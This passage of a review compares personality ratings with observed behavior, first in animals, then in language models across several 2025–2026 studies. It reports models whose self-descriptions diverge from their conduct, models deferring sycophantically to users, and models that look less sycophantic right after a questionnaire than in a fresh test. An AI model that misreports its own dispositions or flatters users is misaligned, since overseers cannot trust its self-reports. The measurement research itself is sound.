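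Nobody has pooled the published correlations between ratings and behavior, so we don't know how much all this has inflated them, but evidence from neighboring fields is worrying. In animal cognition research, the average study has only about a 17 percent chance of detecting the effect it tests for, or 9 percent after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. Studies with so little chance of success exaggerate the effects they do find. The best protection is to choose the pairs of ratings and behaviors in advance and report every correlation, including those near zero, as Uher and Asendorpf, and also Csibra and colleagues, did.

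### Codes or ratings as the yardstick

In the attenuation formula, an unreliable record of behavior lowers the correlation between ratings and behavior as much as unreliable ratings do. Researchers usually treat recorded behavior as the truth and measure how closely the ratings match it, but they disagree about which of the two to trust.

The main argument for codes is that they leave little room for interpretation. *Testing for personality consistency across naturally occurring behavioral contexts in sanctuary chimpanzees* (2022) adds that everyday observation covers many situations and ties an animal's personality to the settings where it lives. It also notes drawbacks, including that observation takes a lot of time and that short records have large random variation.

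Defenders of ratings argue that an objective record can be a bad measure of personality. Observers may fully agree that a monkey attacked nobody on Tuesday, but one day's record reveals very little about how aggressive she is. In the Japanese macaques, the recorded rate of aggression in one period did not predict the rate in the next at all, while three raters' averaged scores for "aggressive" had a reliability of 0.65. If a keeper has known an animal for years, paid attention and remembers fairly, her rating in effect averages over hundreds of sessions. Some personality psychologists conclude from such comparisons that ratings are generally better than behavior codes.

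That conclusion goes too far, partly because the two reliability figures measure different things. The figure for aggression codes measures how consistently the monkeys behaved over time, while the figure for ratings measures how well three people agreed at one time. Katayama and colleagues acknowledge that these are not the same aspect of personality. A fair comparison uses the same kind of reliability for both methods. Fratkin and colleagues compared consistency over time in dogs and found no difference between ratings and codes.

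The ape study did find a difference, with ratings correlating at 0.88 between the two rounds and individual behavior measures at 0.78. This could be because keepers see past daily fluctuations to an ape's lasting character, but they may also simply remember their opinions from five weeks earlier. Uher and Asendorpf are therefore right to warn against relying on ratings alone to show that personality is stable.

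Uher's wider objection is that a questionnaire adapted from human adjectives could miss traits that matter to an ape and include some that don't apply. People have developed a large vocabulary for the differences that matter to them in other people, but had no similar reason to develop one for orangutans, which most people never meet. Uher and Asendorpf instead derived their traits from published descriptions of ape behavior. These included food orientation and sexual activity, on which the apes differed measurably but which the standard models of human personality barely cover. They also argue that raters' general liking for an animal is more likely to influence every favorable score when they rate adjectives than when they rate descriptions of specific acts.

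Weiss (2017), in *A Human Model for Primate Personality*, judges that the trait model from human psychology has worked well for primates, and credits harsh criticism with forcing its supporters to test and refine it. *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success* cites evidence that raters agree about chimpanzees about as well as they do about people, and that the ratings are heritable. Heritability is evidence that the ratings reflect something about the animals rather than differences the raters invented, although raters who know which animals are related might expect relatives to be alike. It doesn't show which acts the ratings would predict.

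Both ratings and behavior records need to be checked for reliability, and a behavior record of unknown reliability is a poor standard for judging ratings. Munch and colleagues (2018) warn that strong observer bias can hide real effects or create spurious ones, and that studies of animal behavior too rarely report measurement reliability. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability and Validity of Behavioural Tests* (2018) found that only 4 of 16 papers on tests for working dogs reported whether independent observers agreed.

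The right measure for judging a rating also depends on what someone wants to know. A shelter that needs to know whether a dog will bite a child should judge a rating by how well it predicts bites. For a question about an animal's general character, no single act is enough, and the best measure recorded behavior can provide is an average over many acts and occasions. Even then, codes have an advantage over ratings when researchers compare both with later codes of the same acts, because the earlier and later codes share the same narrow definition. A fairer test is to use ratings and codes from the same period to predict a separate outcome. McGarrity and colleagues did this with the detection dogs, using trainers' decisions to accept or reject them as the outcome, and neither method predicted those decisions better than the other.

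## Language models' questionnaire scores compared with what the models do

If language models' answers to personality questionnaires matched their behavior, a developer could find out how cautious or agreeable a model is by asking it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) mentions an early sign that this may not work. The open model Mixtral-8x7B scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on a Big Five questionnaire, but 5 out of 5 on a scenario that tested the same trait.

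One model and one trait prove little, so researchers have since compared larger sets of models. *Knowing but not doing* (Jen-tse Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the moral views that models endorse with their moral choices. Huang also co-wrote *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which cites that work among several studies that found a weak link between what models report and what they choose, and a weaker one than in humans. Researchers call this the self-report–behavior gap.

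### How a model takes a questionnaire

A program sends the model a statement, a rating scale and an instruction to reply with a number. In Contreras's study, the message ended with "Rate how well this statement describes your typical behavior" and a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The program sent each statement in a new conversation, so the model could not see its earlier answers. It then reversed the scores for statements that describe the opposite of a trait and averaged them with the rest.

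A language model chooses its words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature, so it may answer the same statement differently the next time. Researchers therefore ask many times and average the answers, which makes the scores very stable. Contreras asked every question 30 times, and the trait scores from the first 15 rounds correlated with those from the last 15 at 0.965 or more. No keeper's rating of an animal is nearly as consistent. But the model doesn't change between rounds, so the correlation shows only that the same program gives the same average answer to the same words.

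Behavior is harder to measure than questionnaire answers. Some researchers give the model a task and count something it does, such as how many cards it turns over in a game. This count is called a behavior code. Others have people or other models score its replies to ordinary requests, which produces behavior ratings. A third source is the log of a model's work on a long job, such as repairing software.

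### Card games and moral dilemmas

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models a Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself in pursuit of a goal. All 12 were instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers had trained them first to predict text and then to follow instructions. They ranged from a small Qwen2.5 model to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B, and none was newer than spring 2025. Each model answered 27 times, three times for each combination of three temperatures and three opening instructions, one of which was blank.

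The same models then did four tasks, also 27 times each. In the sycophancy task, a model first reads a moral dilemma and answers yes or no. The program then asks again, adding that the user would choose the opposite answer because it seems more ethical. A switch counts as conforming. The dilemmas have no objectively correct answer, so a model that switches is not simply correcting a mistake. However, the procedure never repeats the dilemma without the user's opinion, so a model that answers inconsistently will also look sycophantic.

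| Task | What the model does | What the researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, when a bad card costs points and ends the game | Number of cards |
| Social bias | Assigns words such as "peace" and "hatred" to one of two groups, such as Black and White | How far good and bad words go to different groups |
| Honesty | Answers a factual question and gives its confidence, then sees its answer again and gives its confidence again | Overconfidence, and the change between the two confidence scores |
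| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma before and after hearing the user's opposite view | How often it switches |

Honesty has two scores, so there were five measures of behavior to compare with six traits, making 30 pairs. Han and colleagues used research on people to predict the direction of the relationship in 28 of them. For example, extraverts should take more risks, and agreeable people should conform more.

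About 24 percent of the associations between a trait and a task (about 84 of 350) were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent (about 44) ran in the direction expected from humans, compared with 50 percent by chance. The counts are inferred from the percentages for individual traits.

Only 17 or 18 of the 350 associations should have been significant by chance alone, so chance probably wasn't the only cause. The associations may be real but differ from model to model. Higher agreeableness went with more sycophancy among the six large models, as it does in people, but with less among the six small ones, and both results were significant. The tests may also have overstated significance by treating repeated runs of one model as more independent than they are.

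Han and colleagues got these figures by analyzing each model separately. They tested whether GPT-4o, for example, is more sycophantic in the runs where it gives itself a higher agreeableness score. The animal studies did not do the equivalent, which would be to check whether Rosa bites more on the days when her keepers rate her higher. There was also little variation in the models' scores for behavior to follow. In a separate comparison of six models before and after instruction tuning, Han and colleagues found that tuning reduced the variability of Big Five scores by 40 percent. The tuned models also described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic.

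A second analysis pooled all 12 models. Nine of its 30 associations were significant, and four of those nine clearly ran in the expected direction, so the questionnaires still predicted behavior poorly.

Some of the tasks may be poor measures of the traits. The instructions for the card game tell the model to maximize its points and state how many bad cards there are and the penalty for turning one over. A model that can calculate the best number of cards to turn over should give that number whether it is timid or reckless. A weak model may give a different number because it miscalculates.

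The exception was Qwen3-235B, whose associations ran in the expected direction for 23 of the 28 pairs (82 percent). GPT-4o reached 68 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 percent, neither clearly better than chance, and the smaller Llama and Qwen models scored between 43 and 50 percent. If the pairs were independent, chance would produce a result at least as high as Qwen3-235B's only about once in 2,200 tries, which would be hard to dismiss as luck even for the best of 12 models. But the six trait scores come from the same runs and tend to rise and fall together, so a single accidental pattern could put many pairs in the expected direction at once. The count also includes associations too weak to be statistically significant.

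### Tasks that work for people

Han and colleagues based their expectations on published research and did not give their own tasks to people. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) started by testing the tasks in *ActTraitBench* on people. They wrote short scenarios, each meant to bring out one narrow part of a Big Five trait, and had Chinese-speaking volunteers complete both the scenarios and a standard questionnaire. If a scenario did not correlate with the matching questionnaire score, they rewrote or replaced it and tested again. After three rounds they had 11 scenarios, with correlations from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness, in samples of 47 or 94 people.

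One scenario tests sensitivity to beauty. A person or model is buying a plain metal cup for an office desk. The cup costs 99 points and works perfectly, but for extra points it could carry a painting or a line of poetry, or play music. The buyer states how many extra points, from 0 to 99, the upgrade is worth and explains the choice in two or three sentences. GPT-5.4 uses both answers to score the trait from 1 to 5. Four people independently scored 200 of the answers, and their scores agreed closely with GPT-5.4's (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), so careless scoring is unlikely to explain the results.

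The 14 models included DeepSeek-V4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were recent when the study appeared in May 2026, as well as older ones such as GPT-4o. Each answered the questionnaire and the scenarios in separate conversations. Yang and colleagues measured the gap as the average squared difference between a model's questionnaire score *K* and its scenario score *D* on the five traits:

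$$G = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(K_i - D_i)^2$$

The gap between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.445 for people and larger for 11 of the 14 models, reaching 2.17 for MiniMax-M2.5. Much of the difference came from neuroticism. GLM-5's questionnaire score for neuroticism was 1.08, almost the lowest possible, but its choices scored 3.39. Every model except the smallest scored lower on neuroticism in the questionnaire than in its choices, while people's two scores were nearly the same on average (2.82 and 2.89).

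A small gap can be mistaken for consistency. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, had the smallest gap (0.189) because most of its scores were near the middle of the scale, and therefore near each other. Yang and colleagues warn against reading this as consistency. A large gap can also be mistaken for inconsistency, because if every model's questionnaire scores are too favorable by the same amount, the gap grows but the correlation stays the same.

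Yang and colleagues list each model's scores, so one can calculate correlations across the 14 models, as one would across 14 monkeys.

| Trait | Correlation between questionnaire and scenarios, 14 models |
|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.45 |
| Openness | 0.07 |
| Agreeableness | −0.10 |
| Extraversion | −0.16 |
| Neuroticism | −0.42 |

The five correlations average −0.03. In people, the same comparisons gave correlations of 0.38 to 0.56. With only 14 models, a correlation must exceed 0.53 to be significant, so none of the five is significant. The link for conscientiousness may be real, but the sample is too small to confirm it. The human figures are probably too high, because the researchers kept only the scenarios that had worked and checked them on the same kind of volunteers, not on a new sample.

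Scenarios that are informative about people may also be uninformative about models, which don't have desks or spend points. A model's answer about what it would pay for a decorated cup is still a self-description, though a more concrete one than a rating of its love of art. If even these two kinds of answer disagree, the questionnaire is probably a poor guide to what a model does in real tasks.

### Telling a model what personality to have

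Giving a model a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described character, allows a stronger test than observing natural variation. If the model's self-description and behavior have a common source, an instruction that changes one should change the other.

Han and colleagues told their 12 models to be agreeable, using three wordings of the persona, and repeated the questionnaires and the sycophancy task. They then tested how well each score predicted whether a model had been given the persona. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by about 50 (coefficient 3.95). The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. A self-regulation persona also changed the questionnaire scores but not the number of cards that models turned over.

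The effect on behavior was less uniformly absent than the figure of 0.03 suggests. Across the three wordings, the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and the highest value was highly significant. So at least one description of an agreeable character made the models somewhat more likely to give in to the user. When *The Personality Illusion* was presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, its summary more carefully described the effect of personas on behavior as "much weaker" than the effect on self-description.

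Yang and colleagues found a considerably larger effect on behavior, although they emphasize the gap between models' questionnaire answers and their choices in scenarios. They told each model to be high on one trait (a target of 4 out of 5) or low on it (a target of 2), then measured how far its answers and choices fell from the target. In 12 of 14 models, the choices were further from the target than the answers were. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were off by 0.31 and its choices by 0.54.

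But the two targets are two points apart, so a model whose choices ignored the persona would miss by at least 1.0 on average. All 14 models did better than that. Their average miss was 0.59 for choices and 0.44 for questionnaire answers, a fairly small difference. The personas therefore changed both the models' choices and their questionnaire answers on these tasks.

The two studies probably disagree because their tasks differ in how directly they relate to the persona. Yang and colleagues, for example, told a model to be highly open to experience and then offered it a decorated cup. Han and colleagues told a model to be agreeable and then checked whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma, but a kind and cooperative character need not do that. In people, too, agreeableness is only one of many influences on conformity.

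### A questionnaire written for models

Models may differ in ways that the Big Five miss, as Uher argued for apes. If so, a low correlation between questionnaire scores and behavior would be due more to the choice of traits than to the models' answers. Contreras tested this by writing a questionnaire about things models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing with whatever the user thinks. A typical statement is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

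In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 300 such questions. These were 240 statements to rate and 60 scenarios with four possible responses each. A factor analysis, a method similar to the principal components analysis of the hyena ratings, narrowed the 240 statements to 100, which measured five traits. None of the five correlated reliably with a Big Five trait.

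To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 casual requests, four for each trait, and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in all. One request was for restaurant recommendations, which lets a model state bold opinions but doesn't require it to. Contreras then had 151 people, recruited through the site Prolific, rate 300 of the replies, most of which had at least two raters. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated every reply except those from its own developer's models.

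| Trait | A high scorer | Self-report and human raters | Self-report and model judges | Human raters and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refuses doubtful requests, is cautious | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
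| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The human raters and the model judges agreed moderately well, so the replies showed differences between models that more than one observer could see. The models' own answers were nearly unrelated to those differences. Guardedness is the clearest case, because people rated it most reliably and the judges agreed with them most closely on it. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it one of the most guarded.

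Random error in the human ratings weakens these correlations. The ratings' reliability was between 0.31 and 0.62, so even perfectly accurate questionnaire scores would have correlated with them at only 0.55 to 0.78. Correcting for this error raises the correlation for verbosity to 0.71 but leaves those for the other four traits between −0.18 and 0.26.

Verbosity may therefore be a real exception, although 25 models are too few to be sure. The plausible range for its uncorrected correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Models that called themselves verbose also didn't write noticeably longer replies, since self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with word count. It correlated at 0.35 with how often a model offered to do something more, a habit the questionnaire statements describe. Human raters' verbosity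 scores correlated at 0.44 with word count, so word count does reflect verbosity at least partly.

The 20 requests gave the models few chances to show some traits. Raters scored every reply on all five traits, so a model's guardedness score comes mostly from replies to requests aimed at other traits. When Contreras used only the four requests aimed at each trait, the average correlation was 0.01, but with so few replies per model, that figure is weak evidence.

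The questionnaire's scenario questions covered the same habits as its statements, but the two kinds of question ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model that agreed it tends to refuse was no more likely than others to pick the refusing response in a scenario. High internal consistency among the statements on each trait (at least 0.93) had hidden this mismatch, and it can hide the same kind of problem in ratings of animals.

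The result can also depend on who judges the behavior. On responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of other models but at 0.18 with those of people who read some of the same replies. A developer who used only model judges would have concluded that this part of the questionnaire worked. Differences in length and formatting do not explain the gap between the two correlations. The gap is just significant (*p* = 0.04), but it was the most striking among five traits and Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the finding needs to be replicated.

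### Records of models at work

Zhao and colleagues used published logs from other researchers instead of making up tasks. The logs record what models wrote and did at every step while working as agents, carrying out multi-step jobs with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Zhao and colleagues selected 27,803 of 345,667 logs, covering 80 models from GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, the newest models in any of these studies. The jobs are benchmarks, standard sets of test problems in areas such as software repair, security and customer service, although Zhao and colleagues describe the logs as coming from "the wild". Still, nobody chose the jobs to bring out a personality trait.

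Zhao and colleagues measured both actions and language in the logs. To measure actions, they had the model GPT-OSS-120B pick out up to three short quotes from each of the 947,383 steps and label each quote as one of ten kinds of action, such as planning, reasoning or executing. From these labels they computed 211 measures, such as how often one planning step follows another. To measure language, they used a program to count words in the categories of LIWC-22, a dictionary psychologists use to study writing style, which gave 107 more measures.

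They then subtracted the average effect of each kind of job and of each harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. They kept a measure only if it gave similar values in two random halves of a model's logs for the same kind of job, ranked the models similarly in different kinds of job, and differed enough between models. Of the 318 measures, 79 met all three criteria. Most of the animal studies were less careful to show that a behavior reflects the individual rather than the day or the setting.

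The 79 measures formed six factors. Zhao and colleagues named them afterward and matched four of them with a Big Five trait.

| Factor | What raises a model's score | Matching trait | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States a plan at nearly every step | Conscientiousness | 0.12 |
| Deliberate | Analyzes what it has just seen before acting | Conscientiousness | No higher than 0.12 |
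| Responsible | Writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Agreeableness | −0.20 |
| Energetic | Narrates its checking, with words such as "Great" | Extraversion | 0.07 |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences, not terse notes | None | |
| Absolutist | Writes "no", "never", "all" and "always" | None | |

None of the correlations for matched pairs was significant, and the largest had the opposite sign from the one expected. Over all 30 combinations of a factor and a trait, the correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value. Judging from the *p*-values that Zhao and colleagues report, about 65 models took the questionnaire. With that many models, unrelated scores would produce correlations averaging about 0.10 in absolute value. Three of the 30 correlations were significant before correction for the number of tests, but none of those was for a matched pair.

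A noisy record of behavior could produce the same result, as it may have for the Japanese macaques, but these factors do correlate with other things. More planful models succeeded at more of their jobs (a correlation of 0.38), and newer models scored much lower on the responsible factor (−0.68). The factors are therefore reliable enough to show a strong link where one exists, whatever they measure.

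It is less certain what the action labels measure. To check them, one person labeled 56 steps from eight logs without relying on GPT-OSS-120B's answers. Agreement between the two was 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was lower for planning (0.22) and reasoning (0.14), the two labels that the planful and deliberate factors mainly depend on. GPT-OSS-120B marked planning in 22 of the 56 steps, while the person marked it in 11. These figures are rough because they come from so few steps and only one person, who may have mislabeled some of the steps.

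Averaging over hundreds of logs per model removes random labeling mistakes, which is probably why the planning measures were so stable. Consistent mistakes remain, so if GPT-OSS-120B labels a phrase like "next I will" as planning wherever it occurs, models that use the phrase often will appear to plan whether or not they do. GPT-OSS-120B was also one of the 80 models, so it labeled its own logs along with the rest.

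The correlation of 0.07 between extraversion and the energetic factor does not have this problem, because the energetic factor uses only word counts. However, the behavior is a weak match for the trait. A model scores high on the factor for writing "let me check" and "Great, I can see" while it repairs software, whereas the questionnaire asks about being outgoing and full of energy among other people. Even an accurate self-report of extraversion might not predict how often a model writes such phrases. Agreeableness is also a weak match for writing "please", which may depend more on when a developer trained the model than on how cooperative the model is.

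## When a model's self-report predicts its behavior, and why it often does not

A question about a specific behavior should predict that behavior better than a broad question about personality does. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested this on 11 models from 2025 or earlier, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. They measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy with versions of the four tasks from Han and colleagues' earlier study. They varied the kind of question, whether the questions and the task shared a conversation, and whether the model had a persona.

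### Broad and specific questions

The broad questions came from a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. The specific ones followed the theory of planned behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to explain human action. In this theory, people's intention to do something depends on their attitude toward it, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have, and the intention then leads to the behavior. The table shows one statement of each kind that Kocielnik and colleagues compared with behavior in the card game.

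| Kind of question | Statement | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Broad (neuroticism) | "I see myself as someone who worries a lot" | 1 to 5 |
| Specific (intention) | "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" over the next 20 rounds of the card game | 1 to 7 |

A researcher who predicts risk-taking from the broad statement must assume that worriers turn over fewer cards, while the specific statement names the game and the strategy.

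Each specific questionnaire had two versions covering different strategies. The card game strategies were loss-averse and gain-seeking play, and the sycophancy strategies were independent judgment and deferring to the user when uncertain. A model rated the statements about one strategy and then did the task without being told to follow that strategy. The researchers scored how well its behavior matched the strategy in the questionnaire.

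Each model did this 54 times, with 27 combinations of settings for each of the two strategies. The settings were the temperature, the opening instruction and the seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. Kocielnik and colleagues correlated ratings with behavior across each model's runs, then averaged the correlations over the models.

| Task | Specific question | Shared conversation | Separate conversations | Higher of two Big Five traits, shared conversation |
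|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Social bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.03 |

When the questions and tasks shared a conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behavior at 0.25 on average, or 0.40 without the social bias task, compared with about 0.47 between people's intentions and their behavior. The Big Five scores predicted almost none of the behavior. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task, three were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and only one had the expected sign.

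The comparison favored the specific questions, though. They came in two versions, and switching between them could change both the ratings and the behavior from run to run. The Big Five questionnaire was the same every time, so little besides random variation could make a model's scores differ. When Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the questionnaire with the same settings in a new conversation, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the trait. With reliability that low, the attenuation formula implies that a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.06 at most, which is about what they found.

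Low reliability does not fully explain the mismatch between self-report and behavior. Persona prompts made openness scores much more repeatable (0.61), but these scores still correlated at only 0.21 with the card game, −0.08 with honesty and 0.09 with social bias.

The results are more mixed when the 11 models are compared with one another, as animals are in animal studies. Models with higher self-reported neuroticism took fewer risks, as one would expect of people. But models with higher self-reported openness showed more social bias, not less, as one would expect. The other six comparisons were not significant, and 11 models are too few to settle any of them.

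The correlations for specific questions also rest on less evidence than 54 runs per model would normally provide. In every task except the card game, the runs fall into two clusters, one for each strategy. If a model agrees more with the statements about independent judgment than with those about deferring, and also follows independent judgment more closely, its correlation will be strongly positive, even though it reflects little more than one comparison between two strategies. If the model had rated deferring slightly higher, the correlation would be strongly negative.

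In the honesty task, the correlation between self-report and behavior was 0.97 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.73 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Excluding social bias, 33 of the individual models' correlations were significantly positive and nine were significantly negative. If the direction were random, the two counts would be about equal, so the positive tendency is probably real. But it varies far more between models than an average of 0.40 suggests.

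### One conversation or two

When a model answers a questionnaire and then does a task in the same conversation, the questionnaire and its answers are part of the text it works from during the task. A correlation between its answers and its behavior may then arise either because training gave the model a stable disposition that shapes both, such as a tendency to agree with users, or because the model has no such disposition and continues in line with what the conversation already contains.

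Kocielnik and colleagues tested these explanations by moving the task to a new conversation with the same settings but without the questionnaire. The answers would still predict the behavior if both came from a stable disposition, but not if the link depended on having the questionnaire in the same conversation.

For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models' behavior had changed much more than their answers:

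| What came before the moral dilemmas | How often models switched to the user's view |
|---|---|
| Questions about independent judgment | 0% |
| Questions about deferring when uncertain | 43% |
| No questionnaire | 55% |

Models gave fairly similar ratings in both kinds of conversation (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophancy in one kind did not predict their sycophancy in the other (−0.02). The match between ratings and behavior therefore came from the earlier text in the conversation. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 all looked far less sycophantic right after the questionnaire than in a fresh conversation, so a developer who asked a model about sycophancy and then ran a safety test in the same conversation could badly underestimate how often it gives in to users.

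The model may have been responding to the strategy mentioned in the questions rather than to its own answers. In the card game, models turned over 8.1 cards on average after questions about loss-averse play, 18.9 after questions about gain-seeking play, and 8.9 without a questionnaire. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions no strategy, changed the models' behavior. After answering it, they turned over 13.2 cards and switched to the user's view only 17 percent of the time. One could separate the effect of the questions from that of the answers by keeping the questions and replacing the model's answers with opposite ones.

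Honesty fits the idea of a stable disposition better, because its correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. But most of the remaining correlation comes from three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-235B and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97. Seven of the other eight were at 0.15 or below. The two honesty strategies are also compatible, since a model can both report confidence that matches how often its answers are right and keep that confidence stable. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore call honesty only a provisional case.

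Averaged over all four tasks, the correlation stayed positive in separate conversations for only two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0.75 in shared conversations to 0.65 in separate ones, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen3-235B had the second-highest average in shared conversations (0.72), but it dropped to −0.14 in separate ones. Altogether, four models had averages clearly below zero in separate conversations, meaning they tended to favor one strategy in the questionnaire and act more in line with the other.

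### The inverse result for social bias

Of the four tasks, social bias has the most stable correlation between self-report and behavior, and the correlation is negative whether or not the self-report and the task share a conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues say that models whose self-reports show a stronger intention to sort words fairly then sort them in a more stereotyped way. They count this as agreeing with theory, and compare it to people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and end up showing more of it.

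A simpler explanation is the scoring method. The researchers scored behavior by how well it matched the strategy in the questionnaire, either unbiased sorting or fast, intuitive sorting. Suppose a model always sorts words in a stereotyped way, whatever it has just read, and agrees more with the statements about unbiased sorting than with those about intuitive sorting. Its behavior will match the statements it agrees with less, so the correlation will be strongly negative even though the model's intentions had no effect on its bias.

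The models behaved almost like this. Their bias scores in the two kinds of conversation correlated at 0.98, and the questionnaire hardly changed those scores. Kocielnik and colleagues also compared matched pairs of runs, one for each strategy, using the bias scores themselves. The strong inverse relationship then disappeared, leaving a weak positive one (0.16). So the −0.59 probably means that models endorse fair sorting but sort unfairly anyway, not that stronger intentions make them more biased.

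Positive, negative and zero correlations could also all be called consistent with some part of the theory. In people, stated attitudes usually have a weak positive correlation with this kind of test (about 0.15 to 0.25), and only sometimes a negative one. Kocielnik and colleagues also describe the task as a negative control, meaning that questions about intentions should not predict behavior on it, because it measures automatic associations. That would suggest a correlation near zero.

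The choice affects their headline count, in which 41 of 77 correlations were significant and agreed with theory. Eight of those 41 are negative correlations for social bias, and without social bias the count is 33 of 66. In the average of 0.25, by contrast, those negative correlations count as evidence against a match. That is the right treatment for someone who wants to predict behavior, since a model's stated intention to be unbiased gave no reason to expect unbiased sorting.

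### Persona prompts and the text a model writes

Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. If models lack a stable character, a persona might give them one that carries over from the questionnaire to the task. The personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations. For statements about intention, for example, the correlation between the two sets of ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.67.

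But none of the nine models that lacked a positive link in separate conversations gained one. The correlation for sycophancy rose only from −0.07 to 0.09, and the one for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. This was not a very strong test, because the researchers chose personas to be as different from one another as possible, not to differ in the behaviors they measured. Being a discus thrower, for example, does not imply deferring to other people on moral questions.

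Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, got a much more favorable result with personas that did describe the traits they measured. A version of this work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. In the preprint, they combined 50 short biographies with trait descriptions to make 2,250 personas. The descriptions used 104 adjectives at nine levels of intensity, so a persona could be "a bit introverted" or "extremely" talkative.

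Each persona answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. The researchers then gave the model the same description again and asked it to write Facebook status updates as that person. They estimated the Big Five traits from the text using a program that other researchers had trained on people's status updates. Across four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 2-Chat 70B, questionnaire scores correlated with these estimates at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in people.

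The questionnaire and the writing task took place in separate conversations, so the model could not have copied its earlier answers. But both conversations contained the same persona description, and the writing task also required each update to "reflect the person's character". The self-ratings match the updates because the same description produced both. A model told that it is extremely talkative will agree that it is talkative and write chatty updates.

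For GPT-4o, the level of a trait in the prompt correlated at about 0.97 with the model's questionnaire score and at about 0.82 with the estimate from its posts. If the instruction were the only link between the score and the estimate, they would still correlate at about 0.79 (0.97 × 0.82) among the prompts that targeted that trait. A sharper test would be to run the same description repeatedly and check whether the runs with higher extraversion scores also produce more extraverted posts.

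The comparison with people is also uneven. Nobody told the people in the earlier research how extraverted to be, and few would have been as extreme as the lowest and highest personas. The personas' wider range probably raised the correlation, as Csibra and colleagues' choice of extreme dogs did.

Writing is a chatbot's main kind of behavior. A company that wants a cheerful assistant could use a questionnaire to check whether its instructions have worked, at least for tone. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García says the method can be used to test how well an evaluation predicts "behaviour in the real world". Status updates by an invented person are only a small part of that behavior. Han and colleagues' agreeable persona, for example, changed models' questionnaire scores much more than it changed their sycophancy.

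Persona prompts may affect more than tone. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) examines how similar prompts change a model's task performance. But even if a prompt changes both performance and questionnaire scores, a developer who knows the prompt may learn nothing more from the scores.

### Response bias

Most developers want to know how models differ when they aren't given a persona. A questionnaire score helps with this only if it reflects what the statements mean. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) argue that it mostly reflects something else. They gave questionnaires and decision tasks to 56 models and compared the answers with those of large human samples.

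Their explanation is response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one labeled option, whatever the question asks. They describe the answer *x* of respondent *i* to statement *j* with this equation:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

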